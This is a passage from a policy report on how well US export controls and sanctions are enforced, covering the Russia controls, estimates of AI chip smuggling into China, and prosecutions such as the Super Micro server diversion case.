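There is little academic work on sanctions enforcement, and the best-known study is about strategy. The political scientists Bryan Early and Keith Preble describe how OFAC moved from "fishing" to "hunting whales". It went from imposing many small fines, often on individuals and minor firms, to pursuing a few very large cases, chiefly against banks. Such a shift can raise total penalties even if the office does not grow. Suppose an office closes 60 small cases in one year at $100,000 each and collects $6 million. The next year, it spends the same hours on five large cases at $60 million each and collects $300 million, but catches 55 fewer violators.

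Whether it is better to pursue large companies depends on who is breaking the rules. A bank with a large American business has assets that OFAC can reach and a compliance department that reads about other banks' fines, so a $300 million fine on one such bank probably changes the behaviour of dozens. It does not deter a shell company that resells servers. BIS appears to have made a similar choice, since the Commerce Department told Congress that it had adapted to thin resources by concentrating on the areas likely to produce the most deterrence. That is a reasonable use of a small staff, but it also means that penalties could be rising because resources are scarce.

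Comparisons across many countries and sanctions programmes measure whether the target government changed its behaviour, which is a different outcome from better enforcement. The agencies had made no overall assessments of their own, so GAO's 2019 review relied on outside research (17 academic studies, according to FreightWaves). The factors GAO drew from these studies were mostly political. Sanctions worked more often when an international organisation backed them and when the target already depended on the United States for trade, aid or military support. GAO did not highlight enforcement agencies' budgets as a factor, but budgets could still matter, because the studies may not have measured funding or staffing.

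No study appears to have isolated the effect of staffing at an export control or sanctions agency on evasion, mainly because the two influence each other. Legislatures vote for more agents when they hear about more smuggling. Suppose 100 agents detect 50 of the 500 violations committed in a year, or 10 percent. Violations then double to 1,000, Congress pays for 50 more agents in response, and the larger staff detects 75 violations, or 7.5 percent. Without the new agents the rate would have been 5 percent, so the money raised detection by half. But anyone who compares the two years will see a bigger agency, a lower detection rate and 925 undetected violations, up from 450, and may conclude that the money was wasted.

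The problem is worse in practice than in the example, because nobody knows the real figures corresponding to the 500 and the 1,000. Agencies count what they detect, and that count rises with both smuggling and staffing. GAO's 2020 review found that Treasury, State and Commerce all had trouble measuring even how their own sanctions workload had changed.

Economists faced the same problem with police, because cities hire officers when crime rises, and a simple comparison can make police look like a cause of crime. They addressed it by studying hiring that had little to do with local crime. William Evans and Emily Owens used federal grants that paid for extra officers in the 1990s, and found that car thefts, burglaries, robberies and serious assaults fell in the places that received them. This makes it more plausible that export control agents deter crime too, but the result doesn't transfer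 directly, because burglars can see patrol cars, while a chip reseller in Singapore doesn't know how many agents BIS employs.

BIS could make a comparable study possible at little cost. It wants to post 40 more enforcement officials abroad and cannot send them all at once. If it listed cities with similar risks and randomly chose which got an officer in the first year, researchers could compare those cities with the ones still waiting. They would need a measure that does not depend on the officers, because a new officer who inspects more sites will find more violations and make the city look worse. Trade data might work, since a country that imports far more AI servers than its known data centres can hold is probably passing some of them on, and that gap should narrow if the officers deter resellers. Forty postings is a small sample. Smugglers can also move their business to another country,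 so researchers would have to monitor neighbouring countries too.

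## What the controls on Russia show

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips, so researchers can't easily tell whether a change in enforcement altered the flow. The controls on Russia offer a better test because economists have detailed trade records from before and after they began. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners banned a large share of their exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

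### The common list

Researchers who examined Russian weapons from the battlefield found many foreign parts, most often from the American chip makers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan now share the Common High Priority list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry. Its first tier covers integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot make itself. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation equipment, other electronic components, bearings, optical parts, and the machines that make and test such goods.

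The list uses the six-digit customs codes that most countries already put on trade paperwork. A customs officer or a bank clerk can recognise a listed product from its code without knowing anything about missiles, if the seller declared it honestly.

### How far imports fell

Russia stopped publishing product-level trade figures in 2022, so researchers often add up what other countries report selling to it. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that imports of listed goods immediately fell to well under half their pre-invasion average. Direct exports from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland almost disappeared, and by late 2022 Chinese sellers had made up part of the loss. In the July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report that total imports were less than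 half their former value for an extended period and have not returned to the pre-war level.

These figures overstate the fall. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's listed goods in 2023, publishes no product-level data, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. China and Hong Kong also appear to under-report their exports to Russia. An earlier KSE Institute report avoided these problems by using records of individual shipments into Russia. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, which summarises it, imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10 percent below their level before the sanctions.

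The most careful academic estimate falls between the two. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records up to December 2023 with a list of what 35 countries had banned. Each ban applies to a product from a particular country, so the researchers could compare banned German pumps, for example, with pumps from neutral countries and with German goods that were still legal. Direct imports of banned goods fell by an average of 55 percent relative to the comparison goods, or 27 percent after counting what Russia bought elsewhere instead.

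| Source | Goods | Data | Period | Change in total imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute, earlier report | Battlefield goods | Russian shipment records | 2023 | Down 10% |
| KSE Institute, earlier report | Other military components | Russian shipment records | 2023 | Down about 29% |
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned goods | Russian customs records | To December 2023 | Down 27%, relative to similar goods without a ban |
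| Risinger and Hilgenstock | The 50 listed types | Trading partners' reports | To 2025 | Down by more than half for an extended period |

In terms of the leakage model, Russia still obtained about half to nine-tenths of what it used to buy. Leakage was lower as a share of what Russia wanted, because it was rapidly expanding arms production and wanted more chips and machine tools than in peacetime.

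Egorov and colleagues also measured the effect on Russian companies, which is closer to what governments care about. Firms whose pre-war imports included goods that were later banned lost about 14 percent of their revenue relative to other firms, and the loss persisted through 2023. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 percent. This is good evidence that the controls hurt Russian industry, but it is not a measure of how many missiles Russia failed to build, because the army could favour the most important factories when parts were scarce.

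### New routes

Russia replaced its lost suppliers mainly through countries that had imposed no controls. Imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by 138 percent. Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so Egorov and colleagues could separate substitutes from rerouted goods. Rerouting accounted for almost all the increase, and about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the countries that had banned their sale to Russia.

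Russia's supply routes differed by product. Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier chips through the Netherlands, and these purchases jumped from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong then became the largest source, though it alone hardly replaced the Dutch supply. For bearings and optical parts, Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports of these goods probably fell little.

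Central Asia drew much attention early in the war because trade there rose by dramatic percentages. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by an extra 30 percent compared with unsanctioned goods, but the increase was worth a small fraction of the direct trade that the EU had lost with Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock likewise found little large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union. The main exception was network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia sold to the union's other members, chiefly Kazakhstan, in much larger amounts than before.

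China's role is harder to interpret. It now supplies about 75 percent of Russia's listed goods, up from 25 to 30 percent, but the KSE Institute (2026) noted in a June presentation that public data cannot separate Chinese-made goods from Western ones passing through. The distinction matters for the three explanations of leakage. A Hong Kong trader that resells an American processor to Russia generally breaks US law, and investigators could in principle catch it. But there may be no breach when a Chinese factory sells Russia a machine tool that it designed itself and made without controlled American technology.

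### What Russia paid

Higher prices are a second sign that controls are working, because smugglers charge for their risk and the remaining suppliers know the buyer has few alternatives. Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study, that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, so the same quantity cost about twice as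 much.

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for listed goods than China's other customers did. But when they compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with the world price, the premium was below 50 percent for most of the war. Egorov and colleagues divided the value of sanctioned imports by their weight and found no extra price increase.

These results can all be true. Suppose Russia used to buy a German bearing for $30 and now pays $25 for a Chinese one that other customers get for $10, while the average bearing on the world market costs $20. Russia pays a premium of 150 percent over China's other customers and 25 percent over the world average, yet its average price has fallen. In this example, Russia gets a lower-quality bearing. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) did find a shift towards lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.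 The size of the premium also depends on method. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results are sensitive to how they treat extreme prices and mixed units, and they make no causal claims.

Most of the import figures are in dollars, so they need to be adjusted for price increases. CEPII (2025), a French research institute, calculated that prices rose by an average of 12 percent across all Russian imports. If Russia spent 10 percent less on battlefield goods in 2023 and their prices had risen by that average, it received about 20 percent fewer goods. If their prices had risen by 87 percent, as Chinese sellers' prices did, it received less than half as many. The number of parts Russia imported in 2023 was therefore probably well short of a full recovery, even though spending had nearly recovered.

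A high price alone doesn't stop a government at war from buying, however. Russia pays a premium of nearly 300 percent for computer-controlled machine tools from China, yet they are the only tier of the list in which it has increased its imports.

### What the Senate investigators blamed

In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a report on why American chips were still turning up in Russian weapons. The staff, who worked for the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, had spent 15 months reviewing records from BIS and the four chip makers. They blamed both Congress and BIS, and were fairly precise about which failures each was responsible for.

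The staff blamed Congress for too few overseas inspections and for computer systems that dated from 2006. Combined exports from the four companies to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 exports to Armenia were almost 12 times their 2021 level. Yet BIS made 1,304 Russia-related checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, with five in Armenia and none in Georgia. BIS officials told the staff they would do many more checks if they could post more officers abroad. BIS said it needed about $75 million more each year and a one-time $100 million for computers.

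The Armenian and Georgian figures support the funding argument less firmly than the staff implied. BIS also sends pairs of agents on short trips to countries without a resident officer, and it made about a fifth of its Russia-related checks this way. A pair usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week, so one more week of travel could have given Georgia 25 checks. The gap therefore reflects BIS's choice of destinations as well as its budget.

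The staff blamed BIS itself for not requiring chip makers to have any particular safeguards against diversion, and for reviewing the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies from fiscal 2022 to May 2024. None of those companies was among the four chip makers under investigation, all of which fell short of BIS's own recommended practices. The staff also faulted BIS for never punishing a company that went ahead despite a "high probability" of a violation, although its regulations count awareness of that probability as knowledge. Nor had BIS imposed the larger fines its own officials said were necessary.

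The complaint about fines was too sweeping, since BIS had fined Seagate heavily in 2023, though for sales to Huawei. The staff made a stronger point when they noted that BIS had promised a new round of large penalties in January 2024 but announced none in the next 11 months. Those penalties came in 2025 and 2026, after the report. BIS also moved towards the broader standard of knowledge in the Cadence case.

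BIS officials defended the voluntary approach as faster than writing a regulation. They argued that companies usually did what BIS asked, and that a regulation would have to allow for the differences between manufacturers and distributors. The approach also made BIS cautious about upsetting the companies. BIS told the subcommittee that some of the subcommittee staff's requests for records might discourage companies from cooperating, and the staff took this as a sign that BIS had become too dependent on the firms it regulated.

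The most interesting failure that the staff attributed to BIS is the lack of compulsory compliance programmes, because correcting it would partly make up for a lack of money. The staff pointed to American anti-money-laundering law, which requires firms that transmit money to have their safeguards independently tested. If BIS required the same of chip makers, the companies would pay for the auditors, and BIS would need people only to read the results and pursue the worst cases. The report does not estimate how many chips this would have kept out of Russia. Distributors and resellers handle many of the sales, and an audit of a manufacturer would reveal only what the manufacturer could learn about them.

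### What moved the figures

The bans themselves caused the largest change. Governments imposed 86.6 percent of the sanctions on individual products from individual countries in March and April 2022, and direct trade in those products collapsed. This took few investigators, because large European and Asian manufacturers had assets and reputations to lose, and most stopped selling once it became illegal.

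Firms also reacted to bans that governments had not yet imposed. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues' *Threat of Sanctions* (2025) finds that imports of products that governments listed after April 2022 began falling many months before the listing. Imports also fell for products that one country had banned and others had not, presumably because sellers expected the others to follow. The paper estimates that these later rounds of bans reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, about a month and a half's worth. Two-thirds of that loss came from goods that were under threat of a ban but not yet banned.

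By the end of 2023, the remaining trade ran through sellers that Western governments could not easily reach, so the United States targeted their banks. Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, let the Treasury punish foreign banks that handled transactions helping Russia's arms industry, including by cutting off their access to the dollar. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order covered conduct entirely outside the United States and even indirect involvement through a customer.

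The threat follows the deterrence formula. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from payments for Russian trade and would lose $500 million a year without dollars (both figures are invented). It should refuse the payments as soon as it puts the chance of punishment above 0.4 percent. The Treasury doesn't need to catch many banks, and the banks screen payments themselves.

The clearest response came from India. Its monthly sales to Russia of third-tier goods, such as electronic components and cameras, rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July the Deputy Treasury Secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association about such business, and by September sales were down to $7 million. Sales peaked after the warning, perhaps because goods were already on their way, and they might have fallen anyway as a few large orders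 ended. But a 95 percent fall within weeks of the warning is unlikely to be a coincidence.

In China the effect was real but smaller. Chinese exports to Russia fell by nearly 16 percent in March 2024 from a year earlier, after major banks began restricting payments, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets* reports that the United States did not at first carry out its threat, so the early response was to the risk alone. But the 16 percent figure covers all goods. OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024), from a Polish research institute, found that Russia's total imports had fallen by only about 8 percent in the first eight months of 2024, and Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid China. In the first half of 2025 China still sold Russia $1.9 billion of listed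 goods, about 7 percent less than a year before, by OSW's count. Payment had become slower and more expensive, but the supply continued. A bank that does little business in dollars has little to fear from the order, and Russian importers had good reason to look for one.

No comparable movement in the trade figures followed an increase in investigators. BIS's budget was flat from 2023 to 2025, while imports recovered, shifted between countries and then weakened. This does not prove that more agents would have been useless, because nobody tried a large increase. The cause of some movements is also unclear. For example, an investigation could have contributed to the fall in Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar goods, which peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

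### Three views of the same record

In the Russian case, one feature of rule design, the number of governments that joined the controls, decided much of the result. Imports fell when many governments banned the same goods at nearly the same time, and they recovered through countries that had not joined. Better wording would have done less to stop the rerouted Western goods that made up most of the new supply, because the rules already covered them. Vlasyuk, a researcher at the KSE Institute, has proposed requiring banks to monitor trade in controlled goods and block illicit payments, as they already do for money laundering. She adds that banks would need to see public investigations and fines before they took this seriously, so the proposal still depends on investigators and on officials willing to use them.

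The timing of the bank order is the best evidence for the willingness view. The president could have issued it without new money or a new law, but he waited until 22 months after the invasion, by which time Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely recovered. Washington had diplomatic reasons to hesitate, since the order threatened banks in countries whose cooperation it wanted. India's response suggests the delay still did harm.

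The rerouted goods are the strongest evidence for the view that enforcement capacity decides whether controls work. Each one passed through a seller, a shipper and usually a bank that an investigator could have questioned, but an agency with agents in nine foreign locations could question few of them. The case does not show how many of those shipments more agents would have stopped, or whether the traders would have just opened new companies.

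### How AI chips differ

AI chips are easier to control than the parts in a Russian missile. Many companies make ordinary components, and distributors sell huge numbers of them to buyers the manufacturers never meet. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and Nvidia supplies most of them. It can keep track of the companies that buy from it directly and stop selling to one, as it did with Megaspeed.

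Buyers of AI chips are also easier to spot because training a large model takes thousands of chips. Trade records showed purchases of Nvidia-based equipment by Megaspeed, a data-centre company, and its known purchases averaged about $2.7 billion a year. That is about 70 percent of the roughly $3.8 billion a year that Russia spends on all 50 listed types of goods from China, its main supplier.

A price premium that was only a nuisance to Russia could slow an AI company considerably. A government can pay four times the normal price for parts that make up a small share of a missile's cost, but a developer with $1 billion to spend on chips would get a quarter as many at that price. However, the same premium would give a smuggler a profit of millions of dollars on a few crates of servers, enough to justify risks that a box of bearings would not.

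The threat to foreign banks would be harder to copy for AI controls. A bank that sees a payment for listed goods bound for Russia has reason to refuse it. A payment for servers in Malaysia or Singapore is usually for a lawful purchase, and the bank can't tell from the invoice whether the buyer will pass the servers on. Threatening China's largest banks would also risk a much wider economic conflict.

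Russia had to get its components across a border, and customs records revealed its new routes. Similar records would not show a Chinese AI company renting chips abroad.

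## What the AI chip smuggling cases show

Researchers estimate AI chip smuggling from court files, press reports and interviews with dealers in China, because they can't look up smuggled chips in customs tables as they can Russian bearings. Their estimates vary widely, and in the most detailed recent study the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. The American prosecutions provide firmer numbers and some indication of who noticed each scheme and how soon anyone acted.

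### How many chips reached China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023). If its later work is right, that was far too low. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power for training models that China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

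At its core, the method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, largely reuses the CNAS inputs, which are 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sales per dealer, because reporters who found the dealers could rarely check how much they sold.

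Epoch AI also worked from the other end of the supply chain, starting with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025. It lowered the total to account for claims that might be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Combining the two results, it estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

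An H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit arithmetic. An older A100 counts as just under a third of one, and a newer B200 as about two and a half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that the measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
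| CNAS | 2024 | Dealers times sales per dealer | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | CNAS figure projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Alleged cases scaled up, blended with dealer sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the later two both build on the first. Scaling up from the alleged cases to all smuggling also requires a guess at the detection rate, the share of smuggling that those cases represent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases really arrived, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25 percent, which it chose partly by analogy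 with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its total therefore can't serve as evidence of how much smuggling BIS misses, because the calculation already assumes a detection rate.

The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in China in about three months of 2025, after the US government stopped sales of the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. Grey-market prices can be one and a half to two times what server makers charge, so the same goods might have sold for $500 million to $670 million through lawful channels.

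Lawful trade was much larger than smuggling in dollar value but not in computing power. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban. These chips provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The median estimate for smuggled chips is three times that, although this measure understates the H20's usefulness for running trained models. The smuggling looks small next to Nvidia's worldwide shipments. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations by October 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips equals about one-fifteenth of that total.

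Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, and attributes part of the rise to tighter controls. The licence requirement for the H20 closed a gap that had allowed legal sales, but it also gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle, which left BIS with more violations to find.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which doesn't rely on dealers or court files. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because national trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods made in one country travel through another.

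### The Super Micro servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 claimed the servers were for its own use, but most of them allegedly went on to China without a licence.

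The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought, though many accounts treat all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, about $31,000 a chip, that would be about 16,000 chips in under a month, eight times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

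Super Micro's own compliance staff seem to have noticed the problem first. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that they put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and interfered with the audits. When the company's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, prosecutors say, the defendants had put replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly tried the same deception when a Commerce Department officer inspected Company-1's purchases that December. Prosecutors filed charges three months later, more than two years after the scheme began, which the indictment dates to about October 2023 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

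More BIS agents might have shortened that time, but the rules also gave BIS little reason to look. If Company-1 was in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore and had no Chinese parent, no licensing officer would have seen its orders before the November 2026 rule. The exporter's compliance staff had doubts, but exporters generally have no duty to tell BIS when they put a suspicious customer on hold, whereas banks must report frozen payments to OFAC. Requiring such reports from exporters would have cost the government almost nothing and might have brought investigators in before Liaw could get a hold lifted.

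Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It has cut ties with all three, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

On 8 December prosecutors widened the case to include Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the dispute over Commerce's conduct. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Sam Shao, a Chinese businessman, of using his companies as a front to order Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some of whom allegedly have ties to the Chinese military. Shao is also a fugitive.

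Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed by about late February 2025, and that Liaw allegedly kept supplying Megaspeed through other buyers. The hold came about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and 21 months before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

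### The smaller cases

In the $160 million case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025. The $160 million covers H100 and H200 chips that they and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China. Those chips would be worth about $44 million at $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's figures for other cases. Most of the $160 million therefore probably represents chips that never arrived, which suggests that enforcement worked better here than the $160 million total implies.

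The case involving the Malaysia and Thailand route is much smaller. In November 2025 the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors say the group began in 2023 and sent 400 A100s to China through third countries, and that officers stopped two later shipments of newer chips. The 400 chips equal 126 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of the Super Micro total. The public accounts of the Texas and Florida cases don't make clear how investigators first learned of either scheme.

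Two cases from 2026 involve alleged plans to ship technology through third countries. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars of chips from a Californian company and ship them through Thailand. The charges concern chips the defendants tried to buy, so the controls may have held. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. The FBI says the Chinese government was his customer.

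Police in Singapore brought fraud charges in February 2025 over servers that Epoch AI estimates were worth $390 million and equivalent to about 15,600 H100s. The defendants included people connected to the cloud company Aperia. Singapore does not enforce American export law, so its prosecutors alleged that the buyers had lied to the server makers about who would use the machines.

### Where the controls failed

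| Case | Where the control failed | Who noticed first | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to fit the limits; computing power rented abroad | No rule covered it | BIS and the industry both knew | Nobody to charge |
| Florida group | Nobody saw the early shipments | Unclear | Four people charged |
| Hao Global | Nobody saw the early shipments | Unclear | Guilty pleas |
| Greg Lui | Apparently, nobody saw it in time | Unclear | Arrested in October 2026 |
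| Aperia and related servers | Nobody saw it at the time of sale | Singapore's authorities | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Super Micro and Company-1 | Seen inside the company, not stopped | Company compliance staff | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Seen by officials, acted on late | Commerce's own monitoring, 2024 | On the Entity List; Shao charged, Megaspeed not |
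| Dealers inside China | Seen, but out of American reach | Journalists, 2024 | No American remedy against most of them |

Most of the computing power in the alleged smuggling comes from cases that somebody saw and did not stop. Epoch AI found public allegations covering roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents, and it attributes 141,000 to the Super Micro scheme and 111,000 to Megaspeed, together 89 percent. The Megaspeed figure is uncertain. Reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have been in storage or on order for another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

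The dealers don't fit the categories well. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise them with little fear of the police. American officials could still have used evidence of these sales to trace the suppliers, and much of it was public. In August 2024 C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, announced that it had reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the organisations in those documents were already on the Entity List. It is unclear what BIS did with the finding.

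The 89 percent doesn't settle the matter in favour of the willingness view, because Epoch AI's database includes only cases that somebody detected. If Epoch AI's guess of a 25 percent detection rate is right, three-quarters of the smuggling belongs in the "nobody saw it" rows, and the capacity view looks much stronger. At a rate of 80 percent, the willingness view looks much stronger.

Prosecutions are an even narrower sample, because officials must act on a violation as well as detect it. In one version of the leakage model, buyers can lawfully get 30 percent of what they want, officials detect half of the violations, and they act on a fifth of those they detect. Out of every 100 chips a forbidden buyer wants, 30 are legal, 35 go through undetected, 28 go through even though officials know of the violation, and officials block seven. A researcher who read every court file would learn about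 only those seven and could easily conclude that officials always act on what they find.

The court files also give a skewed picture of who smuggles chips. Most of the defendants live in the United States or worked for an American company, because prosecutors can arrest them and get their messages and bank records. A smuggler who buys in Dubai from a dealer in Hong Kong, and never deals directly with an American firm, is much less likely to appear. Investigators also have reason to prefer large cases, so small shipments may matter more than they appear to from the list. The Florida group had sent only 400 chips, but nobody knows how many similar groups there are.

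### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. If the Super Micro indictment is accurate, about $510 million of servers containing Nvidia chips had gone to China in the preceding few weeks. Huang may not have known, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers rather than directly to the companies that use them. Since Nvidia could not see many of the sales where diversion would occur, its lack of evidence was little reason to think that diversion wasn't happening.

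Nvidia has described its conduct more cautiously since then. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026, Nvidia said "strict compliance" was a priority. In a written statement to Congress on 1 December, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a week earlier, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Huang acknowledged a relationship with that executive for the first time in the same statement, so his account of Megaspeed is weak evidence.

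His position changed during the closed interview that followed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee's Republicans said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. Two days later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Inquisitr reports that Huang told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would "get to the bottom" of the question.

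If prosecutors can prove the December indictment, it contradicts the narrower denial about Megaspeed. They allege that Shao and the others sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. They do not accuse Nvidia of anything, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The servers came from Super Micro, so Nvidia could have stopped its own sales to Megaspeed and still have had no record of them.

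Nvidia's best defence is that it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 even though BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to it. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter it has issued since January 2025. If none covers Megaspeed, BIS left Nvidia, which profited from the sales, to decide whether to stop them.

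## What investigators can see: overseas checks, language skills and data systems

In several of the chip smuggling cases, someone outside the US government noticed the scheme first, such as Super Micro's compliance staff, police in Singapore or journalists in China. Once a chip has left the exporter, BIS has to rely on visits by its officers, what its analysts can find out about the buyer, and trade and licensing records. More money would improve all of these, but China's government, BIS's managers and the Defense Department also decide how much investigators can see.

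### Eleven officers

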